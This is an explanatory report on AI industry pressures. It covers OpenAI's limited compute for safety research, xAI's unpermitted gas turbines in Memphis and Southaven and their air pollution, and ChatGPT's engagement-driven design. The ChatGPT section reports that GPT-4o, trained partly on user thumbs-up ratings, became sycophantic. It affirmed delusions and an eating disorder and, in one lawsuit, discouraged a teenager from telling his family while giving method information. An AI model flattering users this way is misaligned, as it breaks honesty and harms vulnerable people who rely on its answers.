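Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the company had shifted its focus from research toward commercial products during her time there. OpenAI dissolved her team too, and she left because she saw no other role there in which she could do the work she wanted. She told the jury that it would be hard for OpenAI to achieve its mission without such work, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

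OpenAI's lawyers asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI takes enormous amounts of compute. She agreed that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". OpenAI's best defense, implied by the lawyers' question, is that it needed products to pay for its chips. This doesn't explain why OpenAI, once it had chips, refused them to safety research.

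Campbell testified for Musk about the company's direction, not about how many chips the Superalignment team received. According to The Mendocino Voice, she learned at the end of 2024 that both teams would close. Kahn reported the end of Superalignment in May 2024, days after its leaders resigned, so his date is more reliable.

### How labs divide their compute now

The available estimates separate the compute used to serve customers from the compute used for research, but they don't divide research compute between safety and capabilities. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, with 40% going to inference and 60% to research and training. It estimates that OpenAI spent about $2 billion on inference and $5 billion on research and training in 2024. Most of that $5 billion paid for experiments and other development work, and only a small part paid for the final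 training of the models OpenAI released. Labs could therefore divide a large pool of research compute differently without turning away customers.

Nobody outside the labs knows how much of this computing power goes to safety, so Gan, writing in November 2026, assumed a figure of 5% of a lab's compute. For Anthropic in 2025, that would have been about $340 million, but the true figure could be several times higher or lower.

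Labs have some reasons not to publish how they split computing power between safety and other work. A rival could use the figures to work out how fast a lab is moving, and the split would be hard to define. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. OpenAI lists it as an alignment technique, but it also makes a chatbot more useful and easier to sell. A lab could count all of it as safety work or none of it, depending on whether it wanted to look careful or efficient.

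Still, a lab could publish its own definition of safety compute and report each year how much it used, and outside auditors could check the figures. Gan points out that monitoring safety compute doesn't make any research findings public, so a lab's need to protect its discoveries is a weak reason to refuse.

Demand for research compute is increasing. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at about $800 billion and expects it to need still more. In his reading of its S-1, the company's core plan is to use its models to develop better ones faster, and it warns that it will lose to rivals if it can't. Compute for capability research then produces a better model, which in turn speeds up research. Safety research may also benefit from AI models that do research, as the Superalignment team hoped, but only if it gets the chips to run them.

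### Whether safety research needs much compute

One could reply that good safety research depends more on ideas and people than on chips. Researchers can study many problems with small models, and designing a test or finding a flaw in an argument takes little compute. The Superalignment team published its work on weak supervisors without getting the compute it had expected.

Gan's model includes a version of this reply. It assumes that half of what a lab normally learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, and that the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. If $s$ is that share, the speed of learning compared with a lab at 5% is

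$$0.5 + 0.5\sqrt{\frac{s}{0.05}}$$

With no dedicated compute, the lab still learns half as fast as it does with the usual 5% share, and with a 20% share it learns only 1.5 times as fast. But these differences add up over a year of safety research, which cuts the danger at later stages to about 60% of its previous level with no dedicated compute, 36% with a 5% share and 21% with a 20% share. These numbers come from assumptions, not measurements, so they support only the conclusion that compute can matter a lot even when half of the work doesn't need it.

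How much compute safety research needs also depends on the kind of research. Theoretical work may need almost none. Testing whether a dangerous tendency appears only in the largest models requires running those models, and may require training several versions of them. Altman and Brockman's preferred approach, rigorous testing of models in development, also requires compute, particularly in the weeks before a release, when other teams at the company want to use the same chips.

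If safety research needs little compute, the shortage did less harm than Leike thought. But then OpenAI could also have granted the team's requests without giving up much compute, which makes the refusals harder to justify.

### Renting from a rival

The scarcity of computing power also makes competing labs depend on each other. Anthropic leases computing clusters called Colossus from SpaceX, which develops the rival Grok models and has drawn complaints over the gas turbines that help power the site. Google, which makes Gemini, invests in Anthropic and is one of its main chip suppliers.

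A company may rent chips to a rival that has more use for them. Suppose a cluster would add 10 a month to its owner's income if the owner used it for its own models, and a competitor with a long queue of customers offers 15 a month. Renting it out brings the owner 5 more a month, which is worthwhile if helping the competitor costs it less than that in lost business.

A lab that rents chips to the leader has less reason to cut its own precautions to catch up, because it earns money from the leader's success, whereas in the simplest race models a lab that comes second gets nothing. But the lease also lets the leader move faster and gives the rival some power over it.

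A rental market also makes safety research look more expensive. If a lab's chips would otherwise sit idle, lending them to its safety team costs little more than the electricity. Once a competitor offers to rent them for 15 a month, the lab gives up that income by lending them to the safety team.

The terms for ending a lease can matter as much as the price. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute, leases 30 of them from a rival, and is obliged by contract to use 60 for customers, which leaves 40 for research. If the rival takes back its 30 units, only 10 remain for capability and safety research together. A long notice period gives the lab time to find other chips, but a short one may force it to cut long research projects first, because they have no customers who could sue.

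### Researchers outside the labs

University researchers and nonprofits have to buy or rent chips in the same market as the labs, but without product revenue to pay for them. They can afford to study small models, and they can examine larger open-weight models that they could never have trained themselves. But they can't examine the internals of the leading closed models without the developers' permission, and they usually can't repeat a large training run to check a lab's claims about it.

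This matters for the public interest because outsiders are the most likely to study harms that a lab has no financial reason to look for. If only the labs can afford an experiment, they decide whether anyone does it.

Governments have set up some public alternatives. The US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024, which gives researchers access to computers, data and models. Contributions from companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic make the program larger, but researchers who depend on donated resources may hesitate to criticize the donors, and a company can stop giving when its own chips run short.

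Britain's Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol that fully opened in 2025, has about 5,400 Nvidia chips. That is enough for serious research on fairly large models, but leading labs use clusters with hundreds of thousands of chips. Many projects share the machine, so each team gets only a fraction of it.

California's SB 53 created a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant partly for research on safe and equitable AI. The law doesn't fund the cluster, so it depends on money from the state legislature or donors. A public cluster avoids the Superalignment team's problem, because no one can take its chips to serve ChatGPT users. But its managers have to compete with the labs to buy chips, and a fixed budget buys fewer when the labs push up the price.

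## xAI's gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

Builders can put up a data center in months, but a grid connection of hundreds of megawatts can take years, because the utility may first need new power lines, a substation or another power plant. xAI, now the AI division of SpaceX, has twice avoided the wait by bringing in its own gas turbines. It set up the first group in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024 and a much larger one a year later in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. In both places it ran turbines without air permits.

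### What a month without power costs

xAI was several years behind its rivals when Musk announced it in 2023. In 2024, it turned an empty factory in Memphis into a computing cluster called Colossus within months. xAI wanted about 150 megawatts, enough for 80,000 households, but the local utility could supply only 50 that August, according to TIME's *We Are the Last of the Forgotten*. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federally owned company that generates the region's power, approved another 150 megawatts in November, but xAI also had to build a substation, according to *xAI Colossus Memphis*, an annotated collection of documents on the case. The head of the local utility told the city council that the limit was "a physics problem, not a political problem".

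A trailer-mounted gas turbine arrives by road and can start generating power within weeks if there is a gas pipeline nearby. Colossus 2, xAI's second and larger data center in Memphis, illustrates how much that speed is worth. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had about 770,000 AI chips in July 2026 and needed nearly a gigawatt. Suppose each chip costs $40,000, including its share of the servers and cables, and is useful for five years. The hardware then costs about $31 billion and loses about $510 million of its value every month, whether or not it has electricity. If xAI could rent out each chip for $2 an hour, a month's delay would cost it $1.1 billion in income.

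The price of electricity hardly matters next to these sums. If turbine power cost $50 per megawatt-hour more than grid power, a gigawatt would cost about $440 million a year more. Waiting a year for the grid would cost about $6 billion, even by the lower estimate.

### Memphis

xAI installed its first turbines in Memphis in June 2024. By the end of March 2025 it had 35, with a capacity of 421 megawatts, according to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), which the civil rights organization later filed in its lawsuit against the company. None had an air permit. The county health department took the view that temporary turbines were "nonroad engines", a legal category for movable equipment, and so didn't need one.

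In April 2025 the mayor, Paul Young, said that the turbines were only for backup and that 15 were in use. Environmental groups then used thermal cameras and found heat coming from 33. In July the county granted a permit for 15 permanent turbines with a combined capacity of 247 megawatts. The permit limits them to 87 tons a year of nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that irritate the lungs and help form smog and fine particles.

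The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a nonprofit law firm, appealed on behalf of the NAACP and a local group. In December 2025 the county's air pollution board voted six to one to dismiss the appeal because xAI said it had removed the unpermitted turbines. The board therefore never decided whether xAI had needed permits for them.

### Southaven

By then xAI was doing the same thing in Mississippi. At a public meeting, its vice president of operations, Brent Mayo, had said the company would be "copying and pasting" what it did in Memphis. On July 25, 2025, he told Mississippi's environmental regulator about xAI's plans for turbines in Southaven. Four days later the regulator replied that the turbines were exempt from permits as long as they stayed on their trailers and left within 12 months.

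The exemption didn't limit the number of turbines, and xAI didn't have to tell the state when it added more. It had 18 on the site by the autumn of 2025, 27 by December, 46 by May 2026 and 69 by the end of July. Those 69 turbines had a total capacity of about 1.8 gigawatts, more than the largest nuclear reactor in the United States can produce.

Federal policy changed in January 2026, when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said in a published rule that it regulates combustion turbines as stationary sources, even portable ones. The passage, quoted in WPLN's *This data center rivals TVA's largest coal plant for climate pollution*, contradicts the reasoning behind both exemptions. xAI kept its 27 turbines running and added 42 more.

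In March 2026 Mississippi granted a permit for a different plant on the same site, with 41 permanent turbines and a capacity of 1,200 megawatts. The permit limits NOx emissions to 423 tons a year. It was granted a week after an xAI official discussed the project at the White House, according to Wittenberg (2026), in *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*. SELC has appealed this permit too. In July the state let 13 of the temporary turbines stay past their 12 months, three of them by up to five months, because deliveries of the permanent ones were late, according to Mississippi Today's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*. Most of the 69 have to stop by April 2027 and the last by July 14.

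### The lawsuit

The NAACP sued xAI in federal court in April 2026 under a part of the Clean Air Act that lets private citizens enforce the law. It is asking the court to shut down the unpermitted turbines and fine the company. Residents have also sued over the noise.

In June the US Justice Department, the governor of Mississippi and the Pentagon's chief AI officer asked the court to dismiss the NAACP's case, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). The Justice Department argued that it could end such a suit whenever it chose, but Judge Debra Brown rejected that argument on October 19. By October 24 the department had filed its own claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the department has this power, according to *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026). The department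 cited national security and the military's use of xAI's model, Grok.

On October 30 Brown also refused xAI's request to dismiss the suit. She held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air quality plan, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). The ruling removes much of xAI's defense, but the court still has to decide whether the company broke the law.

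### What the turbines did to the air

Turbines without strong controls emit NOx, carbon monoxide, fine particles and the carcinogen formaldehyde. Fine particles can get deep into the lungs and contribute to heart disease and early death. The original Colossus is a few miles from Boxtown, a mostly Black neighborhood with a median income of $37,000. Boxtown already had an oil refinery and other heavy industry nearby.

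The evidence on air pollution in Memphis is mixed. A test commissioned by the city in 2025 found no dangerous levels of pollution, but it took readings at only three places over two 12-hour periods. It didn't measure ozone, the main ingredient of smog, and an expert quoted by MLK50 (2025) said its design ignored wind direction. In The Conversation's *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*, University of Memphis researchers used xAI's emission figures in a computer model and estimated that the turbines would raise fine particle levels by about 1%. They then found no clear worsening in satellite data or two days of monitoring.

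At TIME's request, researchers at the University of Tennessee looked at nitrogen dioxide instead. The average rose by only 3%, but the highest hourly reading near the data center rose by 79%. These results don't contradict the Memphis team's, because turbines can emit a lot of nitrogen dioxide while adding few particles. However, a single highest reading is weak evidence, and a nearby TVA power plant may have contributed.

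A community project later found fine particles above the federal annual standard of 9 micrograms per cubic meter at all three of its sites, and above 15 at one of them. The county objected that the EPA doesn't approve the project's low-cost sensors for regulatory use. The researchers had checked the sensors against approved monitors for a month, according to *Community air monitoring project finds South Memphis is regularly exposed* (Stephenson, 2026). A bigger limitation is that the readings can't separate xAI's pollution from that of other sources. They also cover only four months, mostly in winter.

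The evidence from Southaven is much stronger. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a satellite that measures nitrogen dioxide every daylight hour. The researchers compared April to July 2026 with the same days and hours in the previous two years. To remove changes that affected the whole region, they started with the level within 5 kilometers of the turbines and subtracted the level over similar land 10 to 20 kilometers away. That difference grew by an amount equal to about half of the area's earlier average nitrogen dioxide level.

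A second satellite showed that this was the most unusual increase at any of 656 urban locations in the country since 2020. It grew as xAI added turbines and shifted with the wind. Construction before the turbines arrived did not cause a similar increase, and the two nearest power plants would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did to cause it. Gauld and colleagues separately found that the average level within 10 kilometers of the turbines was 50% higher than a year earlier.

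About 116,000 people live where the increase was largest, two thirds of them in Tennessee. Of these residents, 76% are Black and 27% live below the poverty line, compared with 52% and 18% in the county that includes Memphis. The nearest official monitor for nitrogen dioxide is 25 kilometers away. Satellites measure the gas through the full depth of the lower atmosphere, so the studies don't measure exactly what people breathed at ground level.

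Estimates of how much NOx the turbines emit differ a lot. Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), a statement from lawyers for the NAACP, gives the most the plant could emit. The others try to estimate what it does emit:

| Source | Basis | NOx, tons a year |
|---|---|---|
| Qiang and colleagues | Turbine models and hours of use, April to July 2026 | 2,100 |
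| WPLN | xAI's own emission data, July 2026 | 4,400 |
| Earthjustice | Maximum possible | over 5,000 |
| Gauld and colleagues | Satellite images of the plume, March to August 2026 | 8,400 |
| Permit for the 41 permanent turbines | Legal limit | 423 |

The satellite estimate is probably too high, since it exceeds what xAI's opponents think the plant can emit. Gauld and colleagues multiplied their raw result by 1.78 because their method had underestimated emissions at seven other power plants, but this correction may not fit Southaven. Qiang and colleagues found that their lower estimate roughly agreed with gas deliveries to the site. But even the lowest estimate is five times the limit for the permanent plant.

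Qiang and colleagues estimate that the turbines cause 4.4 early deaths a year, a harm they value at $49 million. Using a newer study of how particles affect health would raise the estimate to 8.5 deaths. These figures count only deaths from particles that form from NOx, leaving out ozone, childhood asthma and the particles the turbines emit directly. If the plant emitted as much as Gauld and colleagues think, the estimate of 4.4 deaths would rise to about 18. More than 80% of the deaths would be outside Mississippi, the state that allowed the turbines, because the particles form over hours as the wind carries the gases away.

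Most of this harm was avoidable. Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) adds ammonia to a turbine's exhaust and passes it over a catalyst, which turns most of the NOx into nitrogen and water. Only 14 of the 69 turbines had SCR in late July. The other 55 produced 78% of the electricity and 98% of the NOx. If every turbine had been as clean as those with SCR, the plant would have emitted about 90% less NOx.

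The permanent plant will also harm people's health, even though all its turbines will have SCR. A study commissioned by the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) estimated the damage at $30 to $44 million a year, according to SELC's *New study finds proposed xAI gas plant could worsen regional air pollution* (2026). That estimate isn't comparable with the $49 million for the temporary turbines, because it also includes asthma, hospital visits and the plant's direct particle emissions.

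### What xAI and the city say in its favor

Memphis has economic reasons to want xAI. Shelby County, which includes Memphis, lost more people in 2024 than any other U.S. county, and the previous owner of the Colossus site took $188 million in subsidies and then closed its factory, laying off 500 people. xAI did not ask for a property tax break, and officials expected its property tax to bring in at least $25 million a year. Young proposed spending a quarter of that, about $6 million a year, within five miles of the data centers. The local chamber of commerce, whose largest funder is xAI, argues that the company will attract other employers.

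The company has also promised to pay for renovations at four schools and to build an $80 million plant that would clean sewage water for cooling. The plant could benefit the public, because TVA and a steel mill have also agreed to use the recycled water, so they would take less from the aquifer that supplies the city's drinking water. xAI broke ground on the plant in August 2025, but Musk later said it was on hold until Colossus 2 was finished, according to *xAI Colossus Memphis*.

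xAI says it is quickly removing the temporary turbines as the permanent ones arrive and is investing in emission controls for them. It also says it is spending millions of dollars on sound walls and silencers. The company asked the Mississippi regulator before installing anything in Southaven and got a written exemption.

The benefits to the city don't justify the missing controls, though. Memphis would collect the same property tax from a data center whose turbines had SCR, and the only drawback might have been a slower project.

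### Who pays when data centers use the grid

A data center that uses grid power causes less pollution nearby but can raise other people's electricity bills. The clearest example is PJM, which runs the grid in Washington, DC, and all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM holds auctions in which power plants offer to be available when demand peaks. It accepts the cheapest offers first until it has enough capacity, then pays every plant it selected the price of the most expensive offer it accepted.

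This means a small increase in demand can be very expensive for everyone. Suppose customers need 100 units of capacity and the price is 30, so they pay 3,000. Data centers then add 5 units of demand, and the owner of the last plant PJM needs bids 270, which becomes the price for everyone. The original customers now pay 27,000 for the same 100 units, while the data centers pay only 1,350.

Actual prices rose about as much. The price per megawatt per day was $29 in the auction for 2024–25 and $270 in the one for 2025–26, then hit a cap of about $330 in the next two. PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, recalculated the results without data centers. It attributed to data centers $9.3 billion, or 63%, of the cost for 2025–26, and $23 billion, or about half, of the total cost of the three auctions starting with 2025–26.

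The monitor counts data centers that PJM expects as well as those already running, so customers may be paying for some that nobody will build. Old power plants were also closing, and PJM had become stricter about how much capacity it credits to each plant. Still, the price would have been much lower without data centers.

Higher bills differ from pollution because most of the extra money goes to the owners of power plants, so their gains largely offset customers' losses. High prices can also encourage companies to build new plants. But a household still loses when it has to pay more because of a data center it doesn't use.

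Several companies have promised to prevent this. Microsoft and OpenAI said in January 2026 that they would pay their own way so that their data centers don't raise local electricity prices. In February, Anthropic made a more detailed promise to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centers need and to cover price increases they cause for consumers. For computing power it leases in existing data centers, it promised only to look for ways to deal with the effect on prices.

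In March, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI pledged at the White House to supply or pay for their own power. Parameter's *Mississippi greenlights xAI natural gas plant amid local resistance and legal threats* reports that the pledge isn't binding. xAI could keep it in Southaven by running its turbines, because a private gas plant keeps demand off the grid. Pledges about electricity bills can therefore make pollution worse unless they also cover how a company generates its power.

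They don't cover the climate either. SELC calculates that the Southaven turbines would release 7 to 8 million tons of greenhouse gases a year if they ran all the time, more than any power plant in TVA's region except its largest coal plant. Google has promised to reach net-zero emissions by 2030, and Microsoft has promised to remove more carbon than it emits by then. Both reported in 2025 that their emissions were higher than in their baseline years, largely because of data centers.

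### Whether competition explains the shortcut

xAI used gas because of competition and the shortage of power. Many other companies also use gas. Qiang and colleagues report that the gas-fired capacity US developers were planning for direct use by data centers nearly doubled in the first half of 2026, to 189 gigawatts. OpenAI's large site in Abilene, Texas, also has gas turbines, but they have a state air permit.

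Running the turbines without permits also makes financial sense. xAI applied for approval of the permanent plant after the first temporary turbines arrived in August 2025, and Mississippi granted it at most seven months later. By the earlier estimate, leaving Colossus 2's chips idle for seven months would have cost about $3.6 billion. xAI didn't yet have all those chips, so it would have saved less by not waiting, but even a fraction of that sum is a strong incentive.

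The lack of SCR is harder to blame on a race. xAI fitted it to six of its seven smaller turbines within about five weeks of the first ones' arrival. The larger models may take longer to fit, but the company could have started running them without SCR and added it later. But 55 of the 69 turbines still didn't have it a year after the project began.

A better explanation is that xAI would have paid for selective catalytic reduction (SCR), while other people would have received nearly all the benefit. Qiang and colleagues calculate that SCR on a new turbine prevents about 1.5 times as much harm as it costs over 30 years, but less than it costs if the calculation covers only a single temporary stay. The state's incentives were also weak, because for every $100 spent on SCR, only about $27 of the $150 in lifetime benefits goes to people in Mississippi.

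xAI's position has also changed since 2024, when it was trying to catch up. It became part of SpaceX in February 2026, in a merger that valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion, and it now rents some of its Colossus clusters to Anthropic. Yet it added most of the Southaven turbines after the merger. A company with idle chips loses money every month whether or not a rival is close, so the turbines would have been attractive even without a race. xAI also had unusual political support, which may have made it less worried about the legal risk. The rental deal complicates the comparison with more careful labs, because Anthropic can benefit from xAI's fast construction without having to apply for a permit or answer to the neighbors.

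Making xAI pay for the damage would not have stopped it from using turbines. Qiang and colleagues estimate the damage at $49 million a year, or about $4 million a month, which is less than 1% of the monthly cost of leaving the chips idle. The Clean Air Act allows fines of up to $124,426 per violation per day. One continuous violation from August 1, 2025, to early December 2026 would therefore bring a fine of up to about $61 million, less than the cost of leaving the chips idle for four days. A court order to switch off the turbines would be far more expensive for xAI, so the NAACP's request for a shutdown matters much more than its request for fines. Mary Rock, one of the lawyers on the case, expects other AI companies to watch what xAI can get away with, according to Earthjustice's *The Battle to Stop the AI Industry’s Illegal Pollution*.

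## ChatGPT: user approval, time spent and advertising

xAI's neighbors in Southaven never chose to deal with the company. ChatGPT's users did, and they can stop using it whenever they like, so one might expect the market to protect them better. But a product can please people and harm them at the same time, and OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly on what pleased them.

### How thumbs-up data changed GPT-4o

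In the spring of 2025 most ChatGPT users got GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI revised every few months. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the April revision went wrong. Late in training, the model goes through reinforcement learning, in which it answers sample prompts, OpenAI scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. For the April revision, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used its memory of past chats and gave it fresher data.

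Each change looked good on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines a sycophantic model as one that single-mindedly pursues human approval, for example by flattering people instead of giving them better answers.

An invented example shows how small changes can add up to this. A user asks about a poor business plan. The main signal scores an honest answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' clicks score them at 0.5 and 0.8. If clicks have weight $w$ in the total, the honest answer leads by

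$$[0.8(1-w) + 0.5w] - [0.6(1-w) + 0.8w] = 0.2 - 0.5w$$

The honest answer scores higher as long as $w$, the weight on what users like, is below 0.4. Suppose $w$ starts at 0 and three changes each add 0.15. An engineer who tests any one of them alone finds the honest answer still ahead by 0.125. With all three, $w$ is 0.45 and the flattering answer leads by 0.025. Even a lead this small is enough for training to make the model more flattering in every similar conversation.

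User ratings favor flattery partly because people give them immediately. Someone who is told that her plan is brilliant may click thumbs-up that evening and learn a year later that it wasn't.

The results of OpenAI's usual tests before release looked good. So did those of an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who got the new version with those of other users. But OpenAI's A/B tests measure clicks, preferences between answers and patterns of use, which are close to what the training had rewarded, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy.

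Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. Drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and set up an internal chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing and that some testers worried more about tone and style. In both accounts, OpenAI released the model because test users liked it.

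OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. When a user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that another user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about going hungry, which ChatGPT supplied. OpenAI later admitted that the update had also fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

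The previous version was sycophantic too. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT annoyingly sycophantic, and these included the March update that OpenAI had just restored. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to return to an even earlier version because that would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. ChatGPT kept agreeing too readily with some users until August, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default.

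OpenAI promised two changes that address the cause. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also promised to let behavior problems block a release even when A/B tests looked good. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a click, although a person with a delusion may be satisfied for months with a model that affirms it. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 is consistent with the second promise.

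### Return visits as a target

By April 2025 the share of people who came back to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure for its product team. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users who tested the April version were more likely to return every day. That gave OpenAI a commercial reason to release it, but the decision could also have been an honest mistake, since the company thought the update was an improvement and its users seemed to agree. A lab without rivals could have made the same mistake.

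Commercial priorities better explain why OpenAI had no test to catch it. The company hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT, but it added sycophancy tests to its release process only after the April failure. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI's staff had discussed the danger since 2020, when users of Replika, a companion app built on OpenAI's technology, became attached to their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, said that some of the harm to users was foreseen.

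Evidence from October 2025 bears more directly on competition, because by then OpenAI knew the risk. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the company was under the greatest competitive pressure it had ever faced. He wrote that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included having 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In the same month Altman announced that ChatGPT could be friendlier again, now that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues".

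None of this proves that OpenAI made ChatGPT less safe in order to reach the target. People also return to a product because it is useful, and OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". But a count of daily users doesn't show whether people come back for good answers or because they find it hard to stay away.

### What experiments show about flattery and heavy use

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues tested whether people prefer a chatbot that is bad for their judgment. They first found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. They then ran two experiments with a total of 1,604 participants, including one in which people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot.

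Participants who talked to the sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that chose between the two chatbots by A/B test would therefore pick the sycophantic one. Part of the harm would fall on the other person in the conflict, who may never have used a chatbot. But the experiments measured people's intentions after a short conversation, and their later behavior may have differed.

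In the autumn of 2024, researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and recruited 981 people to use it every day for a month. A humanlike voice made no difference to participants' emotional wellbeing, though the researchers had expected it to. The participants who used ChatGPT the most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes.

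The researchers didn't control how much each person used ChatGPT, so loneliness may have caused heavy use rather than the reverse. Either way, the heaviest users were doing worst, even though they would look like the greatest successes in OpenAI's usage data.

### Users who show signs of crisis

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many users showed signs of serious distress. It also asked clinicians to compare the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o on difficult conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the percentages below, and the numbers of people assume 800 million weekly users:

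| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People | Undesired answers, GPT-5 compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 39% fewer |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 52% fewer |
| Unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 42% fewer |

The estimates don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. About 5% of American adults have serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any product with 800 million users will reach many people in crisis, and it may help some of them.

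Rare conditions are also hard to count, as OpenAI warns. Suppose 50 of every 100,000 users show signs of psychosis. A detector that finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else will flag 40 people correctly and 30 by mistake. The company would then report 0.07% when the true figure is 0.05%. A detector that misses more people could make the estimate too low. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because 5 to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking.

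OpenAI has added many safeguards to ChatGPT. The chatbot now suggests breaks during long sessions and offers crisis hotlines more often. OpenAI also sends sensitive conversations to safer models, searches chats for talk of suicide, and can alert parents if their child seems to be planning self-harm.

Assessments of how well the safeguards work differ. On OpenAI's automated test of difficult mental health conversations, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27% for the first GPT-5 to 92% for the October version. The clinicians, who used GPT-4o as their baseline, found a much smaller improvement, and they agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time. A Stanford psychiatrist who independently tested GPT-5 praised its advice but found that it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI says it has since made its safeguards more reliable in such conversations.

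### What the lawsuits allege and what is established

Adam Raine, a California teenager, took his own life on April 11, 2025, after discussing suicide with ChatGPT for weeks. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis hotline, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and gave him information about a method. His parents sued in August. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, but it denies causing his death. It argues that he misused the product and that ChatGPT directed him to help more than 100 times.

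Raine died two weeks before the release of the update that OpenAI withdrew, so that update played no part. The earlier versions might have.

Allan Brooks's case also shows that the rollback didn't solve the problem. Brooks, a recruiter in Toronto, spent three weeks in May 2025 convinced by ChatGPT that he had invented a mathematical formula that could break the internet. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said the model's tendency to agree had made things worse (Fortune, 2025). Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, later used software to check 200 of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks and found that more than 85% showed unwavering agreement. OpenAI and MIT had built that software to study users' wellbeing, so OpenAI already had a tool that could detect the pattern, but it had not made such checks part of its release process before the April update.

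By November 2025 Hill and Valentino-DeVries had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases show that such crises happen, but not how often ChatGPT causes one in someone who would otherwise have been well.

Many more lawsuits followed in 2026. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight states, including Arizona and West Virginia, filed separate suits against OpenAI on October 14, using the same lawyers. Many of their claims resemble those over teenagers' social media use that Meta settled in August. Private plaintiffs filed five more complaints that week. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families,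 announced three suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

Some of the claims have little to do with flattery or time spent. One couple allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to stop taking the epilepsy medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. If that is true, ChatGPT gave bad medical advice, which a chatbot could do without any commercial pressure to keep people talking.

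It is established that OpenAI released a sycophantic model against some testers' instincts, that it measured return visits, and that its safeguards weakened in long conversations. The claims that ChatGPT's design caused particular deaths and that OpenAI is legally responsible for them are allegations. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* describes legal responsibility as still an open question in San Francisco's courts.

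### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI needs more income from people who don't pay for ChatGPT. It postponed its advertising plans in December 2025, when Altman issued a "code red" to concentrate on improving ChatGPT itself, according to PPC Land. Ads began on February 9, 2026, for American adults on the free version and on Go, an $8-a-month subscription. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) had set out the rules in January:

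- Ads carry a label, appear separately and do not influence ChatGPT's answers.
- Advertisers cannot see conversations, and OpenAI does not sell them users' data.
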